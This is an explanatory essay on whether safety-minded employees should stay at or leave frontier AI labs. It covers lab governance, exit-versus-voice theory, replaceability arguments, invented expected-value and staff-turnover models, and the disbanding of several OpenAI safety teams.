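# Staying at an AI lab or leaving it: how the choice changes who makes the decisions

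## The choice, and the positions it concerns

An AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Some people who work at these companies believe that the technology could do enormous harm and that their employers are taking unacceptable risks in building it, so they have to decide whether to stay. Their choice affects other people because a lab's staff decide how thoroughly to test a model, how much to spend on safeguards and when to hold back a release, and anyone who resigns gives up a part in those decisions. The question is most pressing for people in influential posts who are safety-minded, meaning that they give high weight to preventing severe harm from AI, even if that means slower progress or lower profit.

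People at Anthropic with similar views of the danger from AI have come to opposite decisions about whether to work there. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned with public warnings in September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that two research leaders still at the company had endorsed some of those warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that the company has no plan yet for aligning systems far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and wrote in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees are more concerned.

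### Who decides at a lab

The large labs publish rules for judging whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release. The table shows who does what under three such sets of rules: version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (adopted July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

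| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | In-house experts, who draft a Risk Report and collect comments from colleagues | A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which recommends safeguards | Staff who test for dangerous capabilities before a new model's first external release, with outside experts as needed |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, which approves or rejects the recommendations | An "appropriate governance function"; Google names no person or committee |
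| Who oversees the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers, with procedures for escalation |

Boards have the most authority, but they rely largely on the information executives bring them. In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board, led by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. The committee can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' Dutch news report *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Influential posts change hands fairly often, whether or not anyone resigns in protest. Sam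 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee when it became independent. Of the committee's original members from the staff, only the head of security and the chief scientist still held those or similar roles by the spring of 2025, according to the news report *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

At Anthropic, the board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes an exception. The board and the Trust must approve the decision themselves when the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the claim that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models pose much of it anyway. An individual reasons in a similar way when she says that someone else would fill her post.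 Marks made a similar point about the whole industry, saying that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

Chief executives have power over the decision process as well as its outcome. Under OpenAI's first framework, set up in 2023, leadership made the decisions and the board could reverse them (*OpenAI Grants Board Veto Power*, 2023). The chief executive also appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, and was one of the people they advised. The 2025 version of the framework did not identify the group's members.

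Heads of research choose what the lab trains and how much computing power each project gets. They may also have authority over safety staff. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who led safety at OpenAI, left the company, and OpenAI placed his department under Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. The merger also puts those engineers under an executive who is accountable for research progress.

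Safety teams run the tests that everyone above them relies on, but they have little protection themselves. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, executives decide whether the team exists, how it is staffed and where it fits in the process.

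Ordinary researchers rarely hold formal authority over a release, but they produce the evidence and write the code, and their collective opinion can influence their managers. Anthropic commits to showing the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to all staff with regular clearance. Staff comments go to the two people who decide, and afterwards to the board and the Trust. Employees can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and one of the possible recipients must be an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff can also act across companies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

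For now, much of what is known about a lab's conduct is known only to its employees. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors" of its safety work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

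### What influence consists of

"Influence" at a lab can mean a vote, the power to sign off on decisions, control of a budget or the ability to persuade a leader. Directors have votes, so a board can block a release or replace the chief executive, but it cannot supervise the daily choices that determine how dangerous a model turns out to be.

A sign-off is the authority to approve a step or hold it up. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on training and deployment, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy and proposes changes to it with the chief executive. Glaese described a similar power in August 2026, when OpenAI was applying stricter requirements to its training runs. She said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that however long it took to meet them, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their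 workloads." How much a sign-off controls depends on the stage it applies to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards. An employee whose approval the lab needs only for external release has no formal power to stop colleagues from training a model or using it in-house.

Budget decisions determine whether a safeguard exists. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the company's critical threshold for cyber capability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent. Someone has to argue for using that much computing power on monitoring when colleagues want it for other work.

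An adviser's influence on a leader is the hardest kind to observe. Google DeepMind (2025) described an AGI Safety Council that analyses the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, and advises on safety measures. Its chair is Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, whose advice presumably counts for more than the same advice from a new recruit. A successor inherits a vote or a sign-off on the first day, but may never earn the trust that made the predecessor's advice effective.

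### Exit, voice and the options between them

The usual vocabulary for this choice comes from economics. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) studied how people respond when a firm or other organisation deteriorates. They can use exit, as when a member quits or a customer switches to a competing product, or voice, which means pressing for change "from within". Hirschman also questioned whether competition, which relies entirely on exit, always works well. The encyclopedia entry *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* uses the third term, loyalty, to mean waiting patiently for things to improve. The word also covers the attachment that makes people slow to leave.

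Exit means leaving an AI lab, or refusing to join it, because one objects to what it does. Voice means trying to change the lab from inside by argument, petition, refusal or formal authority. An employee who leaves takes her labour and knowledge with her, but unlike a customer who takes her money elsewhere, she leaves behind a post that somebody else can fill.

Few people face a plain choice between the two. The options in practice are:

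- Staying silent. The employee keeps the job and saves her objections for a more important occasion. The danger is the effectiveness trap: staying silent now in order to keep influence for a later occasion, which may never come.
- Staying and objecting, through internal reports, petitions or, as Hubinger and Marks did, public statements.
- Refusing certain work, such as a particular training run, while doing the rest of the job. Whether this is possible depends on how much the lab needs the person.
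- Moving to another team or another lab, which may take someone from building more capable models to testing them, or to an employer she trusts more.
- Leaving quietly, which avoids a quarrel with former colleagues but tells the public nothing. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team about three weeks before he explained his reasons in public, as DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reported.
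- Leaving publicly, which combines exit with an appeal to outsiders. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 through an essay in the *New York Times* that criticised its advertising plans. Two leading members of an OpenAI safety team had left in 2024 saying that the company put financial gain ahead of reducing the dangers, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026).
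- Leaving to start a rival. Former OpenAI researchers who cited concerns about its governance founded Anthropic, as Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* recalled.

Money is a factor in all of these. Labs pay staff partly in company shares (equity), which become the employee's own after a set period of service (vesting), so someone who leaves before then can lose a large sum. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and Nolan reported that OpenAI was preparing one too. Staff who defend staying therefore usually have a financial interest in the lab's success. Those who have left may still own shares, or may work for a competitor or an organisation that scrutinises labs.

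### Three motives for withdrawing

A person may leave a lab to protect her reputation, so that the public won't associate her with it if its products cause a disaster. This motive depends on what other people know and think, so it gives her no reason to leave a harmful job that will stay secret, but some reason to leave a harmless job that looks bad.

The wish not to take part in a wrong is a separate motive, and it can lead someone to act even when nobody is watching. She may fear complicity, meaning that by contributing to a wrong others commit, she would share responsibility for it. Or she may want to keep her integrity, in the sense of acting in line with the commitments that make up her moral character. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic until February 2026, wrote in his resignation letter of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". This suggests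 such a motive, though Entrepreneur's *Researchers Leave OpenAI, Anthropic With Dire Warnings* (2026) noted that he did not specify why he was leaving. Critics sometimes call such refusals moral self-indulgence, meaning that the person cares more about her own moral purity than about the people her choice affects.

Other people leave because they expect to do more good elsewhere. Engels enjoyed his work at Google DeepMind and had offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but he joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, because of the risks he saw in superintelligent AI. This kind of motive depends on a forecast that evidence can overturn. If METR turned out to have no effect on the labs, someone who had moved there for this reason alone would have reason to go back.

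One resignation letter can express all three motives, and the phrase "keeping one's hands clean" conflates the first two. An argument against one motive may not apply to the others. For example, evidence that a successor would do the same work more recklessly is directly relevant to a forecast of doing more good elsewhere, but hardly relevant to a worry about reputation.

### The argument for staying, and its main rival

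The central argument for staying is based on the replacement effect, the difference between what a person does in a post and what would happen in that post without them. The lab will normally fill the post of anyone who resigns, and people who resign over safety are likely to care about it more than their replacements. If many of them go, there is also a selection effect, a change in a group's make-up because some kinds of people leave or join more than others. Leaving to keep one's hands clean then passes the decisions to people who care less about safety. Similarly, in a 1973 thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a chemist named George would leave a weapons job to a keener man by declining it. Some defenders of the argument accept that staying may mean dirty hands, the condition of someone who does wrong in order to do what is best overall.

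Opponents reply that people often give up little influence by leaving, and that many who stay to use their influence fall into the effectiveness trap, keeping quiet now so that they will be heard later. They say that years at a lab change what a person is willing to object to, and that respected safety researchers give a lab credibility it may not deserve by working there. Some also hold that certain work is wrong to do, no matter what a replacement would do.

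## What becomes of a post when its holder leaves

When a safety-minded employee resigns, the lab may replace her with someone who cares less about safety, which is the outcome that people who argue for staying usually have in mind. It may instead find someone who cares just as much, in which case her departure changes little inside the lab. Or it may abolish the post and either divide the work among other staff or drop it. The argument for staying therefore depends partly on predicting what a particular lab would do with a particular post.

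### Weighing staying against leaving

Suppose an employee could measure everything that matters to her choice in a single unit of expected harm. Let b be how much she reduces risk in her post, for example by insisting on tests that her colleagues would have skipped. Let k be the harm she does by speeding up AI, since faster progress leaves less time to make it safe. Let b′ and k′ be the same figures for whoever holds the post after she leaves, or zero if the lab abolishes it. She can't know what the lab will do, so she uses the expected values E[b′] and E[k′], which she finds by multiplying each possible figure by its probability and adding the results.

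The value of staying is then:

(b − E[b′]) − (k − E[k′])

The term containing b is the protection that would be lost if she left, and the term containing k is the acceleration that would not happen without her. The value of leaving is w + g, where w is the good she would do in her next job and g is the effect of leaving publicly, which could be negative if, say, the announcement only hardened the lab's attitude to critics. She should stay if the value of staying is greater than w + g.

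The figures in this example are invented. An employee reduces risk by 10 units and does 6 units of harm by speeding up AI. She thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the lab will give her post to someone who would reduce risk by 4 units (b′) and do 5.5 units of harm (k′), and a 30 percent chance that it will abolish the post. Her next job and a public departure would together be worth 4 units.

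- E[b′] is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so her departure would cost 10 − 2.8 = 7.2 in protection.
- E[k′] is 0.7 × 5.5 = 3.85, so it would avoid 6 − 3.85 = 2.15 in acceleration.
- Staying scores 7.2 − 2.15 = 5.05. This is more than 4, so she should stay.

Now suppose she has overrated herself and her real influence is half as large, with b = 5. Staying then scores 2.2 − 2.15 = 0.05, and she should leave. A much smaller error would also change the answer. Staying wins only if b is above 8.95, so she should leave even if her influence is just 11 percent smaller than she believes. The table shows the results of some other changes to this invented example.

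| What changes | Value of staying | Compared with w + g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.05 | Stay |
| Her influence is half as large (b = 5) | 0.05 | Leave |
| Her influence and her successor's are both half as large (b = 5, b′ = 2) | 1.45 | Leave |
| The lab is certain to appoint the successor | 5.5 | Stay |
| The lab is certain to abolish the post | 4 | No difference |
| The lab is certain to appoint someone exactly like her | 0 | Leave |

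The case for staying is weaker when the lab would abolish the post than when it would appoint the successor, because this successor does more harm (5.5) than good (4) and the world is better off with the post empty. The value of staying can also be written as (b − k) − p(b′ − k′), where p is the probability that the lab fills the post. A higher p strengthens the case for staying when the successor would do more harm than good. If the successor would instead do more good than harm, as one might expect in a post devoted entirely to safety, a higher p weakens the case, because abolishing the post would be worse than filling it.

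Nobody can measure most of these inputs well. To estimate b, an employee has to work out which decisions would have gone differently without her, and she may never find out why a leader accepted her advice. She also has reasons to overrate it, including her salary, her shares and her pride in her work. E[b′] and E[k′] depend on a person the lab hasn't chosen yet, although someone who knows her deputy and her manager can make a reasonable guess. People who study AI risk disagree about how much harm k represents, and g depends on how journalists, legislators and former colleagues react. She probably knows most about w, since she can at least talk to her next employer. The formula is useful mainly for finding out which assumption a decision depends on, which in the example is her estimate of her own influence.

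### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good through their work. It recommends some jobs at AI labs, so it has a stake in this question. In its early years it put a good deal of emphasis on the replacement effect, which it called replaceability. One of its standard examples was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. She seems to save 100 lives, but if another surgeon would have done most of the operations anyway, her real contribution is smaller.

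The same reasoning can excuse harmful work. In March 2012 Sebastian Farquhar applied it to investment banking in 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*, assuming for the sake of argument that banking does harm. If he turned down a banking job, he reasoned, one of many eager applicants would take it. That person would probably care less about ethics, and so make worse choices whenever the job left room for choice, and would give far less of their pay to charity. Farquhar added that if good people stay out of banking, it will carry on and is unlikely to improve soon. This closely resembles the case for staying at an AI lab. He accepted that some harm would remain, so the job would still have to do enough good to justify it. He left two objections for later articles: what happens if everybody reasons this way, and whether some things are wrong to take part in whatever the consequences.

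Other writers in the same circle found mistakes in the simple version. One is that it considers only the first replacement. The person who takes a vacant job usually leaves another job, which someone else then fills, and so on. Benjamin Todd, who later led 80,000 Hours, called this the "Iteration Effect" in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) and argued that comparing a worker only with their immediate replacement gives the wrong answer. His point matters at AI labs because a safety-minded successor may come from a nonprofit or a government institute that also needs people. The lab then loses little, but the successor's old organisation may lose a great deal.

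The reverse happens when someone takes a job, since the unsuccessful candidate is free to do something else. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that someone who takes a post that an equally suitable candidate would have filled may mostly be advancing that candidate's priorities. If the unsuccessful candidate for a lab's safety post goes to work on climate change instead, the person who took the post has in effect added a worker to climate change.

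A more basic problem is that many employers don't have a fixed number of places. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn described "threshold hiring", in which a firm takes on every qualified person it can find. His example was the trading firm Jane Street, which was expanding as fast as it could find people able to do the work. A new recruit there doesn't keep anyone else out. So when someone leaves such a firm, it has one person fewer, because it doesn't fill the gap with somebody it would otherwise have rejected.

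80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, published in 2014, considered how many extra jobs are created when one more person is willing to do a certain kind of work. In the textbook model of supply and demand, the newcomer lowers wages very slightly, so employers hire a little more and some other workers go elsewhere. If d is how strongly employers respond to wages and s is how strongly workers do, the newcomer adds d/(d + s) jobs on average. This number is always between 0 and 1, and is exactly one half when both sides respond equally.

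The post estimated how many jobs a newcomer adds in several kinds of work. Where a quota applies, as with training places for doctors or barristers in Britain, the figure is almost zero. In banking and consultancy, where people can easily move to other industries, it is probably below one half. In charities, where workers strongly prefer to stay in the sector, it may be between one half and one. For very specialised employers that struggle to find suitable people, the supply and demand model breaks down and the figure is close to one. These were informed guesses, because economists have few estimates of how particular labour markets respond.

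By July 2015 Todd thought the idea of replaceability had done some damage. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, he apologised for having sometimes presented "a misleadingly simple view" of it and for being slow to correct the record. People had been using replaceability to dismiss both the harm they would do in a bad job and the good they would do in a useful one. But replaceability shows only that a person's real effect is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller, and the remaining effect can still be large. Todd also gave moral reasons for caution. Under most moral theories that don't judge acts purely by their results, it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman is about to shoot him anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover had examined the excuse that "someone else will do it" 40 years earlier.

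Five years later, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) discussed how to estimate the effect in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*. Todd defined a "replaceability factor" as a person's real impact divided by their apparent impact. If the surgeon's 100 operations lead to only 10 more survivors than there would have been without her, her factor is 10 percent. Todd thought the best candidate for a job might well achieve twice as much as the next best, in which case replaceability reduces the apparent impact by at most half. Even when hundreds apply, the person hired may be hard to replace, because the gap between the top two can be wide if a few people are far better than everyone else. Todd concluded that the correction was often around 50 percent, which is small compared with the uncertainty about whether an organisation does any good at all.

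80,000 Hours applied these lessons to AI labs in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024). It was responding to people who said that slightly harmful work at a lab makes no difference because so many others want to do it, an argument it found fairly weak. A person who gets an offer is probably better at the work than the runner-up, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggested that the labs were short of talent, so an extra recruit would mean more work got done.

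This advice is about taking jobs, and leaving one is somewhat different. Someone who has been at a lab for years knows its systems and has colleagues who trust her, so the gap between her and her successor may be wider than the gap between two applicants. The effect of leaving also depends on the post. If a lab hires nearly every strong researcher it can find, it loses almost a whole researcher's work when one leaves. For those building more capable models, this weakens the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. But a lab has only one head of safety, one chief scientist and a limited number of seats on its safety committees. These posts are more like the barristers' training places, because their number stays the same when someone leaves unless the lab reorganises. The fear of handing decisions to someone worse is more reasonable for these posts than for most jobs at a lab.

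### How safety staff can speed up AI

Even safety staff with a large b may not have a k of zero, because much of their work also makes AI more useful. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. 80,000 Hours notes that the method has helped developers control their models, and that many people regard it as an alignment technique. It has also arguably sped up the whole field, because customers want models that follow instructions and their money funds the next generation. Some critics of working at labs add that research into how models work internally can show engineers how to make them more efficient.

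80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, though it says experts disagree sharply about which research does. It thinks training bigger models on more data speeds up AI progress the most. Work done on a model after its main training contributes less directly, but it improves products and so attracts investment. In the first version of its review, published in 2023, 80,000 Hours called advancing AI capabilities in general "probably harmful". In the updated version, it recommends avoiding work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI, but allows for exceptions.

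There are also arguments that acceleration does less harm than it seems, or even some good. If researchers hold back now while the supply of computing power keeps growing, progress might be more abrupt later, when the systems are more dangerous and there is less time to study them. An unusually responsible lab, if one exists, might also reduce the danger by staying ahead of careless ones. These arguments make k uncertain but don't reduce it to zero, and an employee who relies on them has reason to be careful, because they also favour her employer.

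Only the difference between k and k′ matters in the formula. If a safety researcher's work on making models more obedient also makes them easier to sell, and her successor would carry on the same work, the acceleration happens either way and has little bearing on her choice. In the invented example, the difference is only 0.5 if the lab appoints a successor, but 6 if it abolishes the post and nobody does the work. The objection that safety staff speed up AI is therefore much stronger against people the lab wouldn't replace. Skill has no simple effect, because a more talented researcher may achieve more for safety and also accelerate AI more with the same piece of work.

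### What happened to three teams at OpenAI

OpenAI has disbanded three teams that worked on the long-term dangers of AI or on the company's stated mission. These cases offer some evidence of what a lab does with such posts, though public statements give more detail about where the people went than about who gained the power to decide.

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, Sutskever to start the company Safe Superintelligence, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI then broke up the team. Other research units absorbed its functions, according to a timeline in Creati.ai's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026).

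OpenAI made Jakub Pachocki, its director of research, chief scientist in Sutskever's place, and John Schulman, a co-founder, took over the leadership of alignment research. Schulman had similar concerns about safety, but he held the post for only about three months. When he left for Anthropic in August 2024, he said he wanted to concentrate on alignment. OpenAI also disbanded the alignment team, to which it had promised in 2023 a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Researchers who move to other groups have to compete for computing power under those groups' priorities, even if their own research topic stays the same.

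The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. It ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. He wrote in a farewell essay that its economic researchers would work under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and that the rest would join various teams. He was also working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team. Most of the work could therefore continue elsewhere in the company, but Brundage's own influence as an adviser was harder to pass on.

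Mission Alignment, which took on some of those projects, lasted less than a year and a half. Altman announced in September 2024 that Achiam would lead it. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded it and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. (Platformer's author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.) Achiam became "chief futurist". OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganisation and said the staff would do similar work in their new roles, but didn't disclose those roles, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*.

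How much protection was lost depends on what the team had been doing, and accounts of that differ. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) cited OpenAI's description of work to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Another version of the same TechCrunch story, quoted by Ftrain, described a team that communicated the company's mission to the public and to staff. Platformer's account is closer to the second version. If that version is right, disbanding the team probably ended less technical safety work than the team's name suggests, though it may still have removed a group whose job was to remind colleagues of what the company had promised.

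Achiam then left OpenAI in July 2026, after nearly nine years there. At the time of the announcement, the company hadn't said who would succeed him as chief futurist or whether the post would continue, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026). Unlike in Brundage's case, OpenAI dissolved Achiam's team while he was still at the company and apparently willing to stay.

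### Does someone worse take the seat, or does the seat disappear?

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams and moved their members elsewhere, rather than putting a less cautious manager in charge. For the most senior posts, the evidence is closer to the usual argument for staying. OpenAI needed a chief scientist and appointed Pachocki at once, and when Heidecke left, Glaese took over his safety department. None of this shows that Pachocki or Glaese cares less about safety than their predecessors did, though leaders who also answer for research progress may find it harder to give safety priority, whatever their personal views.

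Three teams at one company are a small, non-random sample. Reporters notice when a lab closes a safety team, but seldom when it fills a vacancy with a competent successor, so the record makes abolition look more common than it is. The record also contains little evidence about Anthropic or Google DeepMind, where safety staff may have more support from the leadership or may simply have attracted less press coverage.

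It is also unclear whether the departures caused the teams to close. When a leader resigns, her team may lose the one person able to defend its budget. But executives may also lose interest in the team first, and she may resign because of that. In that case she has less influence than her title suggests, and staying wouldn't save the team. A team can also close without its leader resigning, as Mission Alignment did, and this risk lowers the estimate of b. Suppose, in the invented example, that there is a 30 percent chance that the lab will soon dissolve the employee's post even if she stays, leaving her with other work that accelerates AI just as much but does nothing for safety. Her expected b drops from 10 to 7. Staying then scores 2.05 instead of 5.05, and she should leave.

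The OpenAI cases also suggest that abolishing a post rarely reduces both b′ and k′ to zero, although the example assumes it does. Both are zero only if the lab saves the money and nobody does any of the work. A growing lab is more likely to spend the money on another employee. It may also keep the rest of the team and give them new tasks, some of which improve its products. If the lab loses most of the protection but keeps most of the acceleration, so that b′ is 1 and k′ is 5, the value of staying in the original example rises from 5.05 to 6.25.

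An employee who expects a worse successor can try to influence the choice by training a deputy who shares her concerns, or by leaving when a suitable person is available. If she expects the lab to abolish her post, she would do better to get her team's duties written into the company's published safety rules or a board committee's remit, so that executives have to reassign them openly when they reorganise. She might also ask which colleagues would keep their access to computing power and senior managers without her. If several of them would follow her out, the loss would be larger than an estimate based on her post alone.

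## How repeated departures change who works at a lab

The effect of one resignation depends mostly on what the lab does with the vacant post. Many resignations over several years can change the make-up of the whole staff. If safety-minded people leave faster than their colleagues, and the lab recruits from a pool with few of them, the staff will include fewer people each year who are likely to object to a dangerous project. This can happen without anyone at the lab intending it, and each person who left may have had good reasons.

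### A simple model of turnover

Take a lab whose workforce stays the same size. Let c be the share of staff who are safety-minded. Each year a fraction q of them quit, along with a fraction u of everyone else, and the lab hires one new person for each one who leaves. Let r be the share of safety-minded people among the new hires. Next year's safety-minded share is then:

c(1 − q) + r[cq + (1 − c)u]

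The term c(1 − q) represents the safety-minded people who stay. The expression in square brackets is the number of people who leave, which equals the number of vacancies. Multiplying it by r gives the number of vacancies that safety-minded recruits fill.

The figures in this example are invented. A lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 are safety-minded (c = 30 percent). Safety-minded staff quit at 30 percent a year and other staff at 10 percent, and 15 percent of new hires are safety-minded. In the first year, 90 safety-minded people and 70 others leave. The lab hires 160 replacements, 24 of them safety-minded, and ends the year with 210 + 24 = 234 safety-minded employees, or 23.4 percent. The share falls to 18.6 percent after two years and 15.1 percent after three, and eventually settles at about 5.6 percent.

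Even if nobody leaves in protest and both groups quit at the same rate of 10 percent, the share of safety-minded staff still falls, to 25.9 percent after three years and 15 percent in the long run, because the recruits are less safety-minded than the staff they join. This could happen at a lab that began with a small group of people worried about AI and later hired from the general market for engineers.

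| Invented case (all start at 30%) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded staff quit at 30%, others at 10%; 15% of hires are safety-minded | 23.4% | 18.6% | 15.1% | 5.6% |
| Everyone quits at 10%; 15% of hires are safety-minded | 28.5% | 27.2% | 25.9% | 15% |
| Everyone quits at 10%; 5% of hires are safety-minded | 27.5% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 5% |
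| Safety-minded staff quit at 30%, others at 10%; 30% of hires are safety-minded | 25.8% | 22.6% | 20.2% | 12.5% |

Over three years, extra quitting causes most of the fall in the share of safety-minded staff. In the first case, it accounts for about 11 points of the 15-point fall, and hiring accounts for the other 4. Hiring matters more in the long run, since it would take the share from 30 to 15 percent by itself, and extra quitting then takes it from 15 to 5.6. The starting share doesn't affect the final share, because the ratio of safety-minded staff to others ends up equal to the ratio among recruits multiplied by u/q. In the first case, the ratio among recruits is 15 to 85 and u/q is one third, which gives 5 to 85, or a share of 5.6 percent.

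To hold the share at 30 percent despite the extra quitting, the lab would have to fill 90 of its 160 vacancies (56 percent) with safety-minded people. Hiring a group only as safety-minded as the existing staff isn't enough, as the last row of the table shows, because the safety-minded ones will also leave early.

Real labs have been growing, which makes hiring even more important. If the lab in the example also grew by 50 percent a year, the safety-minded share after three years would be 13.8 percent with the extra quitting and 18.2 percent without it. The extra quitting would lower the share by about 4 points rather than 11, because so many of the staff would be new. A safety-minded executive at a fast-growing lab may therefore influence the make-up of its staff more by changing how it recruits than by persuading unhappy colleagues to stay.

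The model assumes that people's views are fixed, but employees can change their minds. In the first year of the example, the lab would keep its 30 percent if 66 of the other 766 employees, about one in twelve, came to share the safety-minded view. That seems possible after a serious accident. The model also gives averages for a large workforce, while only a few people decide about releases. On a committee of ten, one resignation can change the safety-minded share by ten points, and who appoints the successor matters more than how often people quit.

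### Who leaves first, and what happens to those who stay

Safety-minded people differ in how much they will compromise, and the least willing will tend to leave first. They may also be the people most likely to refuse an instruction or take a dispute to the board, so a lab can lose more of its internal opposition than you would expect from the number of departures. Hirschman noticed in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* that the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, although they would have complained most effectively if they had stayed.

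When the more sceptical members of a group leave, the average belief among those who remain is stronger, even if none of them has changed their mind. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer who has long warned about AI, suggested in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* that this might explain why some cults become more fanatical after a prophecy fails. The usual explanation is that members who have given up their property for a belief can't bear to admit they were wrong. He took the name from a method physicists use to cool a cloud of atoms, in which letting the fastest atoms escape lowers the average energy of the rest. After the sceptics leave, the remaining members also hear mostly from each other, which may make them more extreme.

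Moderates tend to be the ones who leave a cult, whereas a lab may first lose its most alarmed employees. In both cases the group's average opinion moves away from that of the people who left. Once the most outspoken critic of a lab's plans has resigned, an employee who used to seem moderate becomes the most critical person left, and her colleagues see her differently. Yudkowsky warned that when a group removes its outliers, "someone else will become the oddball". He also suggested that an articulate person who disagrees with everything makes milder disagreement easier for others, though he was talking about internet forums and admitted that his theory of how to run them might not have served him well.

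The evidence in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* consists of anecdotes about cults, a split among the novelist Ayn Rand's followers, and a mailing list that moved to the left after most of its libertarians quit. One anecdote comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a classic study of a flying-saucer cult, but critics have since challenged the study's reliability. The claim that people's views become more extreme when they deliberate with like-minded others has better support. Glaeser and Sunstein (2007) discuss this tendency, called group polarization, in *Extremism and Social Learning*, and researchers have observed it in many settings. A team that leans slightly towards releasing a model might therefore become more confident about releasing it if nobody in the meeting disagrees, but this is an inference from other kinds of group.

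Departures can also cause more departures. When a safety-minded employee's allies leave, she has fewer people to sign a petition with her or back her in a meeting, so she has less reason to stay. If q in the invented example rises by one percentage point for every point the safety-minded share falls below 30 percent, the share after three years is 12.2 percent instead of 15.1.

One resignation at OpenAI suggests that the urge to leave had spread beyond the most alarmed employees. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major launch, resigned in October 2026, writing that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues" who had decided that the industry's current path was unacceptable. Yet he was not especially worried about human extinction, according to *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, a newsletter post by the AI commentator Zvi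 Mowshowitz. More moderate people would be the next to leave if the most alarmed had already gone, but they would also leave if conditions at the company had worsened. The post adds that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week, so a realistic q would have to include dismissals.

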